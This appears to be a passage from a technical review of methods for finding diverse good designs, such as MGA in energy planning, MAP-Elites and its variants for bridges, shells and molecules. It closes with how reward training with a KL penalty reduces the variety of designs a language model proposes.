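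For choices like that, *The optimum is not enough* uses integer cuts. After each solution, the program adds a rule that forbids that exact combination of choices and solves again. If the footbridge team caps carbon at 600 tonnes and forbids C, the next cheapest bridge is D. In a model with many small choices, though, the next solution may be the same bridge with one different bolt. The team can avoid this by applying the cuts only to the main choices, such as material, form and construction method.

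The paper then sorts features into "must-haves", which appear in every design found, "must-avoids", which appear in none, and "real choices", which appear in some. The labels depend on how thorough the search was, so a feature may look like a must-avoid just because the program stopped too early.

The rule for measuring difference can also bias the results. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, used MGA to decide which power grid lines to switch on. Hop-skip-jump penalises lines already in use, so it tends to produce grids with fewer connections, which operators usually don't want. Crozier therefore added a version that rewards switching on unused lines, and found that the choice of rule greatly changed the number and quality of the solutions.

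Her study also shows that alternatives can replace a plan that doesn't work, not just suit different preferences. Grid operators often plan with a simplified model of power flow, and the best plan under that model sometimes fails under the full physics. Crozier tested MGA on 13 networks where this happened, and it found a workable plan for every one.

### Knowing how much is left to find

Most of these methods stop after a set number of runs, whether or not they have covered the region. ORACLE, the method that Turan and colleagues propose, measures what is left. It keeps two approximations of the near-optimal region:

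- The inner region contains the designs found so far and every blend of them. All of it is known to be near-optimal.
- The outer region contains everything that the program has not yet ruled out.

The true region lies between the inner and outer regions. At each step, the program finds the point in the outer region that is furthest from the inner one. It then runs the full energy model to find the near-optimal design closest to that point. The new design enlarges the inner region. If no near-optimal design exists at the point itself, the program also removes the part of the outer region that contains it. The search ends when the largest gap between the two regions is smaller than a limit the user sets.

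In the wind and solar example with 1% slack, suppose the program starts with only the all-wind plan and a solar range of 0 to 100 units. The point furthest from that plan is 100 units of solar, and the closest plan to that point within the budget has 50. The inner region therefore grows to cover 0 to 50 and the outer region shrinks to the same range, which completes the map in one step.

Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with 10% slack and six power technologies. They measured the gap in gigawatts, as the largest possible error in the capacity of any one technology. ORACLE cut the gap to 1 GW after 30 runs and to 0.1 GW after 144, which took about four and a half hours in total. None of the five other methods they tested reached 1 GW in 200 runs. Random directions, minimum-maximum search and a simplified random method cut the gap from about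 40 GW to about 4.5 GW, while hop-skip-jump barely reduced it.

Those numbers show only what could be proved from each method's own results. When Turan and colleagues used ORACLE's finished map to check what the others had covered, random directions and minimum-maximum search were within about 0.8 GW of the full region. Both had covered most of it, but this could not be shown from their own results. The comparison left out modelling all alternatives because of that method's computing limits. SPORES may have been at a disadvantage, since it was designed for models with many locations and this one treats Switzerland as a single point.

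Turan and colleagues also took two rival methods and looked for the near-optimal design farthest from any that each had returned. For minimum-maximum search, it was a plan with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, with carbon capture on some of the gas. The closest plan the method had returned had a lot of wind and no solar. For hop-skip-jump, it was a plan with large amounts of gas, wind and solar. Someone who saw only the hop-skip-jump results might conclude that a plan with a lot of wind can't also have a lot of gas and solar.

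Blending the minimum-maximum designs is an easy way to get very close to the missing plan, since the region that the method covered was within about 0.8 GW of the whole. A team with a convex model should therefore show some blends as well as the extremes. Hop-skip-jump covered too little of the region for blending to help much.

ORACLE's guarantee depends on convexity, so it does not cover choices between trusses and arches. The test included only six quantities, and the calculation that finds the furthest point gets slower as designs accumulate. That calculation would probably still be a small part of the total time for a large model that takes hours per run.

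### What energy planners have found

Real energy models can be almost as flat as the invented one. Neumann and Brown, in *The near-optimal feasible space of a renewable power system model*, applied minimum-maximum search to a European electricity system divided into 100 areas. For a fully renewable system, 0.5% slack was enough to change onshore wind by about 200 GW in either direction and offshore wind by about 150 GW. With more slack, planners could leave out whole technologies:

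| Extra cost | What a fully renewable system could do without |
|---|---|
| 4% | Onshore wind |
| 7.5% | Offshore wind |
| 10% | Solar |

Even when costs were allowed to rise by 10%, the system still needed over 500 GW of onshore or offshore wind power, some hydrogen storage and some new transmission capacity. Knowing these minimums is as useful to planners as knowing what they can change, because a government can't avoid arguments over them. When the target was a 95% cut in emissions, any single country could give up any one generation or storage technology for less than 5% extra cost, with its neighbours making up the difference.

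The study covers electricity alone and uses one set of cost estimates. If those estimates are wrong, the minimums could move too.

*Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compared six studies of European countries, Europe as a whole and the western United States. When plans could cost up to 2% more than the cheapest one, wind capacity changed by up to 47% and solar capacity by up to 68%. These are percentages of all the renewable capacity in the cheapest plan, so the change relative to wind capacity alone is larger than 47%. Both figures are the largest from a selection of studies, and a typical model may allow smaller changes.

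Alternatives within the budget can be much worse than the cheapest plan as well as much better. In *The optimal is not always the best*, de Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues used SPORES to generate 260 carbon-neutral energy systems for Portugal in 2050, all within 10% of the least cost. They used 80 runs to find variety in technologies and locations, and another 180 that also pushed the use of one of nine technologies up or down. They then calculated each system's life-cycle environmental impacts, which the search had ignored. These ranged from 50% lower to 350% higher than those of the cheapest system.

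The cheapest system was in the worst quarter for land use, near the middle for climate impact and in the best quarter for materials. Wind-heavy systems tended to have lower environmental impacts. Systems with a more varied mix of technologies tended to have higher ones, although variety is often a goal in energy planning because it makes a system more resilient.

The rankings depend partly on how the team searched. Most of the 260 systems came from runs that pushed a technology in one direction, so a system in the worst quarter of this set isn't necessarily in the worst quarter of all possible systems. The search also didn't minimise impacts directly, so there may be affordable systems with less than half the impact of the cheapest. Neumann and Brown make the same point about regional fairness, which they measured only afterwards. If a team can calculate a quality such as land use, it should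 minimise that quality directly within the budget, and use MGA to look for qualities the team can't calculate.

### How much slack to allow

One objection to MGA is that someone has to choose the slack, and a different choice gives different alternatives. Lombardi and colleagues report that studies usually use between 2% and 20%. They describe the evidence for this range as narrow, consisting of past decisions in the British energy system and pilot studies with stakeholders.

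A percentage also depends on what the total includes. Suppose the planner in the wind and solar example adds 5,000 for a grid connection that every plan needs. The least cost doubles to 10,000, so 1% slack is now 100 instead of 50, which is enough for an all-solar plan even though nothing about wind or solar has changed. For large systems, a small percentage can also be a large sum. Neumann and Brown's fully renewable system costs 246 billion euros a year, so leaving out onshore wind, at 4% extra, would add nearly 10 billion euros a year.

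A team can avoid much of this problem by reporting the slack at which each option becomes available, in money as well as in percentages. People can judge whether doing without onshore wind is worth about 10 billion euros a year, whereas "onshore wind is optional at 5% slack" depends on the choice of 5%. For the footbridge, D becomes available at a slack of about 3.3%, or 100,000 euros more than C.

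It makes sense to keep at least those designs whose scores fall within the model's margin of error of the best score. If the difference in cost between two designs is uncertain by 5%, there is little reason to discard one for being 2% more expensive.

### Computing time

Neumann and Brown's main results needed 384 runs, one for each combination of eight groups of technologies, two directions, eight levels of slack and three emissions targets. Each run took 6.5 hours on average, so running them one after another would have taken 104 days.

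Few teams need that many. Minimum-maximum runs are independent, so 50 machines could have finished the set in a little over two days. A team can also test fewer levels of slack or use a coarser model. Neumann and Brown switched from two-hour to three-hour steps for another 1,584 runs, which took 3.5 hours each. *Funplex* (2024) adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to explore near-optimal designs more efficiently. Lombardi and colleagues describe other studies that used surrogates to produce more than 50,000 results.

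The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to ask fewer questions. For example, finding out whether a country can do without new wind farms takes one extra run, in which the program minimises wind capacity within the budget.

### Too many alternatives, and the wrong ones

Kchaou and colleagues had about a million plans for making hydrogen in Morocco and sending it to Belgium, too many for anyone to read, so they used machine learning to reduce them to a few rules and typical designs. For example, if wind power is limited, the affordable plans tend to use solar power and storage and ship the energy as methanol. If storage is limited, they tend to use wind and ship ammonia or methane.

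Summaries of this kind can mislead readers who treat the designs as a representative sample. The share of alternatives that include solar, for example, depends on the search method and on which quantities the team chose to vary. A share of 90% therefore does not mean that solar is 90% likely to be a good idea.

Some alternatives differ only in ways that nobody cares about. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) criticise MGA studies for varying the model's variables without checking that the results matter to the people affected. Two plans might differ in battery capacity, which residents hardly notice, but put the same number of turbines next to the same village. The remedy is to vary the quantities people named when the team drew up its objectives, such as turbines per district or days of river closure.

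Other alternatives waste the budget on supply that isn't needed. If the planner in the example can build more supply than necessary, 1% slack allows up to 101 units of wind, one of which is useless. *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models* (van de Laar, 2025) proposes judging alternatives by dominance across the decision variables. On this test, the 101-unit plan is irrelevant because the 100-unit plan dominates it, needing less wind and no more solar. On a simplified energy model, van de Laar found that established MGA methods tended to produce fewer non-dominated alternatives than a method designed to find them.

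The test works when less of everything is better. But it would reject a plan with spare capacity that some people might want in case a power station fails, so a team should look at the plans it rejects.

### Extremes that cannot be combined

When a chart shows minimum and maximum values, readers may be tempted to pick the value they like from each row. In the wind and solar example with 1% slack, the minimum is 50 units for wind and zero for solar. A plan with both minimums would supply only half of what is needed.

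The same risk arises with real results. Neumann and Brown's European system could omit either onshore or offshore wind, but not both. Kchaou and colleagues found that solar, wind and storage could each be left out while keeping the cost within 10% of the minimum. But their hydrogen plants have no grid connection, so a plan with neither solar nor wind would have no electricity.

Neumann and Brown point out that in a convex model, every total between a technology's minimum and maximum is possible. This applies to one total at a time, and doesn't show how to divide it between countries or what else the system would need. To check a combination, a team can fix one choice and search again, for example by setting onshore wind to zero and then finding the least offshore wind that the budget allows. A chart of minimums and maximums should come with at least one complete plan for each end, so that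 readers can see what else has to change.

### Five levels of use

Lombardi and colleagues accept that one cheapest plan may be enough for a rough estimate of what a transition will cost. For studies that recommend what to build, they set out five levels of MGA:

| Level | What the team does | In the wind and solar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge limits | States that other plans may cost nearly the same | "An all-wind plan is cheapest, but we did not test others" |
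| 2. Verify claims | Minimises or maximises a technology that the report calls essential or unnecessary | With 2% slack, no wind is needed |
| 3. Show flexibility | Reports ranges and substitutes at several levels of slack | Solar can supply 25 units at 0.5% and 50 at 1% |
| 4. Map the region | Describes the whole near-optimal region and calculates other qualities across it | Land use for every affordable mixture |
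| 5. Design with stakeholders | Lets the people affected direct the search and narrow the results | Residents ask for plans with fewer turbines nearby |

The second level gives the most benefit for the effort, because one or two runs can overturn a claim that a whole report depends on. It also works for auditing someone else's study. The fifth level has had only small trials so far, and Lombardi and colleagues call for larger ones.

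Much of this also applies to buildings and bridges, but with weaker guarantees. The fourth level depends on convexity, which is lost when the optimiser must choose between trusses and arches. The second and third levels only need an optimiser that accepts a cap on cost. However, an evolutionary algorithm can't prove that every affordable bridge uses steel, so the team should also start a search from an engineer's hand-drawn timber bridge before calling steel essential.

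## Searching for different kinds of design

MGA searches for designs unlike those already found, without specifying how they should differ. A team that knows which differences matter, such as material or construction method, can instead search for the best design of each kind. Quality-diversity search looks for all of these in one run. Designs compete only with others of their own kind, so a cheaper steel bridge can't displace a timber one.

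### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, which has become a popular method of this type. The user chooses a score and one or more features, which are properties that sort designs into kinds without ranking them. Each feature has several classes or ranges of values, and each combination of these is a cell. The program then works as follows:

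1. It generates some random designs, scores them and puts each one in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a varied copy of the design stored there.
3. It calculates the copy's score and features to find out which cell the copy belongs in.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or holds a design with a worse score, which it discards.
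5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

For the footbridge, the features could be material and construction method, with the equal-weight score from earlier, where lower is better.

| Material | Built on site | Prefabricated |
|---|---|---|
| New steel | B (0.425) replaces A (0.500) | Empty |
| Timber | C (0.550) | D (0.583) |
| Reclaimed steel | E (0.500) | Empty |

The archive keeps D, which has the worst score of the five, because no other design is in its cell. It drops A, the cheapest bridge, because B is of the same kind and scores better. A town with only 2.1 million euros to spend could therefore not afford any bridge in the archive.

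One of the empty cells is for prefabricated new steel, which nobody has evaluated yet. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because no such design exists or because the search failed to find it. Hagg, Gaier and colleagues (2025), in *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics*, also warn that a search will systematically miss good designs that its variables cannot describe. An engineer should therefore look at each empty cell before anyone calls that kind of bridge impossible.

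### Choosing the features

The features decide which designs the search can hide. With the same five bridges and the same score, other features give different archives.

| Features | Bridges kept | Bridges lost |
|---|---|---|
| Material and construction method | B, C, D, E | A |
| Material | B, C, E | A, D |
| Construction method | B, D | A, C, E |
| Cost, in steps of 250,000 euros | A, B, C, E | D |

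Sorting by cost happens to return the trade-off front, including A, but it loses D because C costs nearly the same and scores better. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* also distinguishes features taken from the design variables from those taken from the objectives.

 That paper (2026) sets up MAP-Elites both ways, the first to cover the range of each variable and the second to show trade-offs.

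An objective such as cost is usually a weak choice of feature, because nobody wants an expensive bridge for its own sake. Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues (2023), in *Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms*, recommend features where both high and low values could be desirable. Good candidates for the footbridge are qualities that people care about but the score leaves out, such as its form or the height of its arch. River closure could also be a feature if the team isn't sure how much it matters.

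Features can also replace a weight that people are reluctant to set. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) searches for ways to reconfigure a power grid by switching its connections. Its features measure how far a plan departs from standard operation. Operators can then compare a high-scoring plan that changes a lot with a lower-scoring one that changes little, without first deciding how heavily to weight the risk.

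Mouret and Clune describe earlier work on soft robots in which an optimiser rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, although researchers tried many settings to encourage it. Rewarding the material in the score might have led to robots with too much of it. MAP-Elites can treat the amount of bone as a feature and look for the best robot at each level, so researchers can see how using more bone affects performance.

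Features should vary independently, or much of the archive will stay empty. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (Mashak, Schrum and Alexander, 2026) sorted molecules by their numbers of atoms and bonds. Molecules with more atoms have more bonds, so the filled cells formed a diagonal strip across the grid. Using construction method and river closure as features for the footbridge would cause the same problem.

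### How many cells

For a feature measured in numbers, the user sets a lowest value, a highest value and a number of ranges. Mashak and colleagues use this rule:

cell number = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × number of ranges, rounded down

Suppose river closure, from 0 to 50 days, is divided into five equal ranges of 10 days. D closes the river for 2 days, which gives 0.2 and puts it in cell 0, and C closes it for 42 days, which gives 4.2 and puts it in cell 4. The boundaries are arbitrary. Bridges that close the river for 39 and 41 days go in different cells and both are kept, whereas bridges that close it for 41 and 49 days compete for one place.

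Dividing each feature into more ranges preserves more designs, but the number of cells grows quickly. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and five give 100,000. Mouret and Clune also describe a version that starts with large cells and divides them during the run.

Some methods avoid fixed cells. *An Analysis of Phenotypic Diversity in Multi-Solution Optimization* (Hagg, Preuss and colleagues, 2021) describes Voronoi-Elites, which accepts every design until the archive is full. After that, whenever a new design arrives, it deletes the worse-scoring of the two designs with the most similar features. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) instead measures how well a whole collection covers the range of features, without dividing that range into cells.

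### Learned features

People can usually name only two or three features, so Hagg, Preuss and colleagues had a program learn features from pictures of the designs. They tested it on a search for eight-sided polygons, using 16 variables to move the corners. The score rewarded symmetry, and the hand-picked features were area and perimeter.

To learn features, they used an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild the picture from them. Those numbers became the features. The program searched with them, retrained the network on the best shapes and searched again. Two learned features gave about as much variety as the hand-picked pair, with better scores. Five or ten features gave around 50% more variety than the other methods tested, but lower scores.

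The 50% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Hagg, Preuss and colleagues measured variety by comparing pixels, and the network learned its features from the same pixels. Learned features are also hard to explain to a council, and they reflect only what the training data contains. A network trained on drawings of finished bridges would not learn how long building each one closes the river. Learned features therefore work better alongside the features people have named than in place of them.

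### A trade-off front in each cell

Ordinary MAP-Elites still needs a single score inside each cell, which is why the footbridge search lost A. Changing the score to cost alone would keep A but lose B. *Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity through Gradient Assistance* (2023) describes a version, Multi-Objective MAP-Elites (MOME), that stores a whole trade-off front in each cell. A new design enters if no design in its cell dominates it, and the program removes any designs that the new one dominates.

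For the footbridge, A and B can now share a cell because neither dominates the other, and all five bridges survive. D remains even though C dominates it, because C is in another cell.

*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2024) explains that researchers score such an archive by adding up the hypervolumes of its cells' fronts. With a reference point at 5 million euros and 1,000 tonnes, D adds 817 million euro-tonnes to this total, but it would add nothing to the hypervolume of a single overall front.

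MOME can still lose designs. According to *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025), when MOME limits the size of each front to save memory, it deletes designs at random. A later version deletes the most crowded design first.

Mashak and colleagues compared MOME with other methods for finding molecules that could control light in optical devices. They had four objectives: a ratio measuring the desired optical response, two properties with target ranges, and energy per atom as a rough guide to stability. They ran each method 20 times, evaluating about 2,000 molecules per run.

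NSGA-II did best or tied for best on three objectives and came second on the optical ratio. MOME with a 20 × 20 grid had the highest hypervolume and filled the most cells, but its best values on individual objectives were middling. A simple evolutionary algorithm that optimised only the optical ratio achieved the best value for it, but its molecules were too unstable to be of practical use. MAP-Elites also optimised only that ratio but mostly avoided such unstable molecules, which Mashak and colleagues attribute to its diversity.

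MOME did much better with 400 grid cells than with 100, perhaps because the larger cells in the 100-cell grid made dissimilar molecules compete, which eliminated useful starting points. MAP-Elites, however, had a higher hypervolume with 100 cells. Since the better grid size differed between the two algorithms, a team should try at least two sizes before trusting the results.

### Constraints and shell structures

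Sfikas and colleagues adapted MAP-Elites for problems with constraints. Their version, FI-MAP-Elites, keeps one archive of valid designs and another of invalid ones. Each cell in the second archive holds the invalid design closest to meeting the constraints. A small change to one of these designs may make it valid, so the program generates new designs from both archives.

The invalid archive is also useful to people. With a 600-tonne carbon limit on the footbridge, the valid archive would hold C, D and E. The invalid archive would hold B, which exceeds the limit by 20 tonnes, rather than A, which exceeds it by 200. The council could see that no new steel bridge met the limit and that one came close.

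The team tested the method on curved concrete shells, with a limit on how far each could move under load. They scored each shell by its elastic energy, a measure of how much it deforms, with lower scores being better. The features described the shell's shape, such as its height in the middle and how much its arches differed. The grid had 256 cells, and each run used 50,000 evaluations. For comparison, they ran a single-objective optimiser available in Grasshopper.

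| Shell | Cells filled by FI-MAP-Elites | Cells filled by the single-objective optimiser | Best energy, FI-MAP-Elites | Best energy, single-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, corners fixed | 94.3% | 0.6% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Square, corners free to slide one way | 88.9% | 0.7% | 0.72 | 3.01 |
| Vault with four arches | 66.9% | 0.8% | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The gap in cells filled is partly due to how Sfikas and colleagues counted. For the single-objective optimiser, they counted only the final population, which had settled on nearly identical shells. For FI-MAP-Elites, they counted an archive from the whole run. Sorting every design the single-objective optimiser evaluated into cells would almost certainly have filled more of them. Mouret and Clune made this fairer comparison in a test on neural networks, keeping the best design per cell from everything each rival had evaluated, and MAP-Elites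 still filled more cells.

Searching for variety did not always lower the quality of the best design. FI-MAP-Elites found a better shell than the single-objective optimiser in two of the three cases, and in Mouret and Clune's test MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Mouret and Clune suggest that designs of other kinds serve as stepping stones to good ones that a narrower search would miss. But their paper is a preliminary draft whose experiments they planned to redo, and for the square shell with fixed corners the single-objective optimiser found the better design. A team that wants the best score should therefore run an ordinary search as well.

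The engineers also learned from the archives that the best shells with fixed corners were high in the middle. When the corners could slide, the best shells were barrel vaults, and a separate group of good shells had a lower middle. The engineers would not have seen that second group if the search had returned only the best shell for each case.

*Evolutionary Seeding of Diverse Structural Design Solutions via Topology Optimization* (Xie, Pinskier and colleagues, 2024) applies MAP-Elites to topology optimisation, in which a program determines where to put material within a given space. Standard solvers improve one layout step by step and can get stuck on a mediocre one. Xie and colleagues report diverse, high-performing designs on three basic problems.

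### Using a surrogate

Filling many cells takes many evaluations. The full simulation of the Stuttgart office takes seven minutes, so 50,000 evaluations would take 243 days on one machine. With a surrogate that takes 50 milliseconds per evaluation, they would take about 42 minutes.

*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes a method called SAIL that builds its surrogate model during the search. Like the girder search, SAIL alternates between simulating designs and refitting the model. It chooses what to simulate by running MAP-Elites on the model to find, for every cell, a design that looks either promising or uncertain enough to be worth testing. Finally, it runs MAP-Elites on the model's predictions alone to fill the archive.

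In *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, Gaier and Asteroth (2018) report that SAIL found hundreds of good designs on a two-dimensional aerofoil problem with several orders of magnitude fewer evaluations than MAP-Elites. In *ARCH-Elites*, Galanos and Yannakakis (2021) used a pre-trained surrogate to rearrange city blocks at two sites in Boston.

Such an archive keeps the design with the best predicted score in each cell, so the optimiser's curse applies to all of them. The prediction errors are probably largest for unusual designs, because the surrogate was trained on few like them, and those are the designs this search is meant to find. The team should simulate each design in full before showing it to anyone, starting with the kinds that have been simulated least.

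### Multimodal search

Two very different designs can perform equally well. Bridge B and the concrete bridge, for example, have the same cost and carbon. Multimodal search looks for sets of such designs. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes the aim of multimodal search as finding several peaks, which are designs that no small change can improve. These peaks can perform equally well, and some methods also keep lower-performing ones.

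Multimodal search needs no features because it measures difference in the design variables. It would suit a team that has one trusted score and wants to choose among different designs that score well. It is less likely to find D, which scores worse than the other bridges. It would keep D only if it retained lower peaks and no small change to D produced a better-scoring bridge.

Designs can also have different variables but the same shape. In the polygon study, turning all the corners by 45 degrees changes the values of the variables but not the shape, so eight sets of values can describe one polygon. A method that spreads designs across the variables may therefore return several copies of the same polygon. When Hagg, Preuss and colleagues allowed more of these duplicates, quality-diversity search kept finding varied shapes. Their multimodal method, which restarted a local search from many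 points, found less variety, but all its shapes were perfectly symmetric. They recommend the multimodal method when quality matters more than variety.

### Comparisons with NSGA-II

In *Can Pareto Fronts Meet the Splitting Condition*, Thomas, Nicoletti and colleagues (2023) asked how much choice NSGA-II and MAP-Elites each give designers among options with similar performance. They ran each algorithm 30 times on the layout of an electric car and its battery, aiming for a long driving range from a small battery. Both algorithms could change the car's width, its wheelbase and three seat measurements.

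They removed the dominated designs from the MAP-Elites archives and divided all the fronts into ten bands by driving range. Within each band, they compared how much each of the five measurements varied. MAP-Elites gave significantly more variety in 49 of the 50 comparisons, all except the wheelbase in the band with the longest range.

The result is less surprising than it looks because Thomas and colleagues built the MAP-Elites features from the same five measurements they then used to test variety. They also grouped designs by driving range but not battery size, so the extra variety may have come with larger batteries. The study still shows that a trade-off front can hide alternative layouts with the same range, and that using features can recover them.

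In the polygon study, NSGA-II produced the least variety of the three methods. Its objectives were a large area and a short outline, which circles always satisfy best, so it returned circles of different sizes. Voronoi-Elites treated area and outline length as features and found many other shapes, including some close to the best trade-offs. This variety is useful only if people might want a shape other than a circle.

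These comparisons also depend on which version of NSGA-II the researchers ran, since Ambrosini found that versions perform differently. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) says that few studies compare quality-diversity search with multi-objective or multimodal search. It criticises one such study in which MAP-Elites could use every feature separately, while the multi-objective algorithm received only one combined measure of diversity.

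Quality-diversity search and multi-objective optimisation may be more alike than they seem when given the same information. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrite quality-diversity search as a problem with a huge number of objectives, and report results competitive with leading quality-diversity algorithms.

### When the extra evaluations are worth it

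The footbridge doesn't need MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune point out that the method is unnecessary when a program can set the features directly. Material and construction method are both design variables, so the team can run an ordinary search for each of the six combinations, with a trade-off front if there are several objectives. The team would then also have to evaluate a prefabricated steel bridge.

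MAP-Elites is useful when there are too many kinds to search separately, or when the program can determine a design's features only by evaluating it. The shells are an example of the second case, because their features depend on several control points at once. There is also some evidence that one combined search finds better designs than separate searches do. Mouret and Clune cite a study in which MAP-Elites did so for each cell.

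| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The objectives cover what people care about | A trade-off front |
| A solver can give exact answers, and people can say how much loss they accept | MGA |
| There are a few kinds, and the team can fix each one in advance | A separate search for each kind |
| There are many kinds, or features emerge only on evaluation, and evaluations are fast | MAP-Elites, or MOME with several objectives |
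| There is one trusted score, and several designs may reach it | Multimodal search |

Whether a search for diverse designs is practical often depends on how quickly each design can be tested. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes MAP-Elites as inefficient in its use of evaluations. MAP-Elites could still find nearly 4,000 robot designs in one run because the program quickly tested how well each robot moved.

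MGA has the advantage of limiting how much worse an alternative can be. MAP-Elites has no such limit, so a prefabricated bridge costing 8 million euros would keep its cell if the search found nothing better of that kind. *On the Use of Survival Selection Methods for Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation* (2026) covers a related approach that sets a quality requirement, as MGA does, and then makes a fixed number of designs as different from each other as possible. A team using MAP-Elites can mark designs that fall outside an agreed slack, but it should keep them in the archive, since a poor design may be the only evidence of what that kind of bridge would cost.

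The choice of search method also depends on the stage of the project. Thomas and colleagues suggest MAP-Elites for early work, when designers want variety, and NSGA-II for later work, when they want clear rules linking dimensions to performance. Hagg, Preuss and colleagues similarly recommend quality-diversity search when a team hasn't decided whether to optimise a particular property. Once the town decides that shorter closures are always better, river closure should become an objective instead of a feature.

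A team that has already run another optimiser can start by sorting its stored designs into cells. This needs no new simulations if the features can be calculated from the saved variables. Mashak and colleagues sorted the designs this way for every method they compared. The searches that did not use features filled fewer cells, so the team will probably find some cells empty. It can then use its remaining simulations on those that an engineer thinks a design could fill.

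## Keeping variety when a trained model proposes the designs

The searches described so far make new designs by varying or mixing old ones. Some teams now have a trained model propose them instead. This may be a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that writes a description of a bridge or the code that draws it, an image generator, or a model that writes the formulas of molecules. These models propose some kinds of design far more often than others, and a ranking can only compare the designs it receives. If a model describes 200 steel bridges and no timber ones, the trade-off front will contain no timber bridges, and the timber cell in a MAP-Elites archive will stay empty.

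### What reward training does to the options

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and at that point it can produce many different answers to the same request. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make answers with a high reward more likely, and subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model so that the text stays coherent. The training maximises:

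average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets its weight.

At the best balance, reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) is the same for every design. Otherwise the training could gain by moving some probability from a design with a lower value to one with a higher value. Rearranging gives:

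new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The formula is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that models lose variety because common training settings make low variety the target, and that more computing power or better data would not prevent this.

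Suppose a model initially proposes bridges B and D equally often, and the reward is 1.00 for B and 0.90 for D. After training, the model is exp(0.10 ÷ β) times as likely to propose B as D.

| β | Share of B and D | Chance that 20 samples include D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% and 27% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 88% and 12% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% and 0.7% | 13% |

At β = 0.02, a team would need about 450 samples for a 95% chance of seeing D at least once. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, and at that setting B would be more than 10⁴³ times as likely as D. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives the same limit for image generators, with all the probability moving to the image with the highest reward as β approaches zero.

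*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) is more optimistic about the same formula. It argues that the penalty keeps the probability of every option the starting model could produce above zero, so the model cannot collapse onto a few answers. The probabilities do stay above zero, but if D's is 0.7%, someone who reads twenty proposals will probably not see it.

Rewarding equally good designs equally does not solve the problem. Suppose an automatic check gives every valid bridge a reward of 1 and every invalid one 0. The formula implies that if the starting model proposed steel nine times as often as timber, the trained model will too, whatever the value of β. Real training can reduce variety further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended with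 the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it was more likely to give from the start. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this happens because a real model may be unable to reach the ideal spread of valid answers. When β is small, training then favours a model that repeats one valid answer over a more varied model that sometimes gives invalid ones.

The rewards themselves may favour familiar designs, so training could make an unusual bridge disappear from a model's proposals even when people think it is just as good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a model trained only to predict text gave it a higher probability. If a reward contains this "typicality bias" with weight α, training raises the starting probabilities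 to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and two equally good designs that began at 60% and 40% end at 92% and 8%.

### How similar the output is

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers were on 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. A separate program turned every answer into a list of numbers, which the team used to calculate how similar two answers were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

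When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 could have come from one if every model had its own distinct style.

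Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above 0.70 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the team decided which ideas were different. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8 under one sampling method, so some sameness remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that if the 25 models were indistinguishable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of them. Jiang and colleagues found only eight, so a second model probably adds some variety, though less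 than its different name and developer might suggest.

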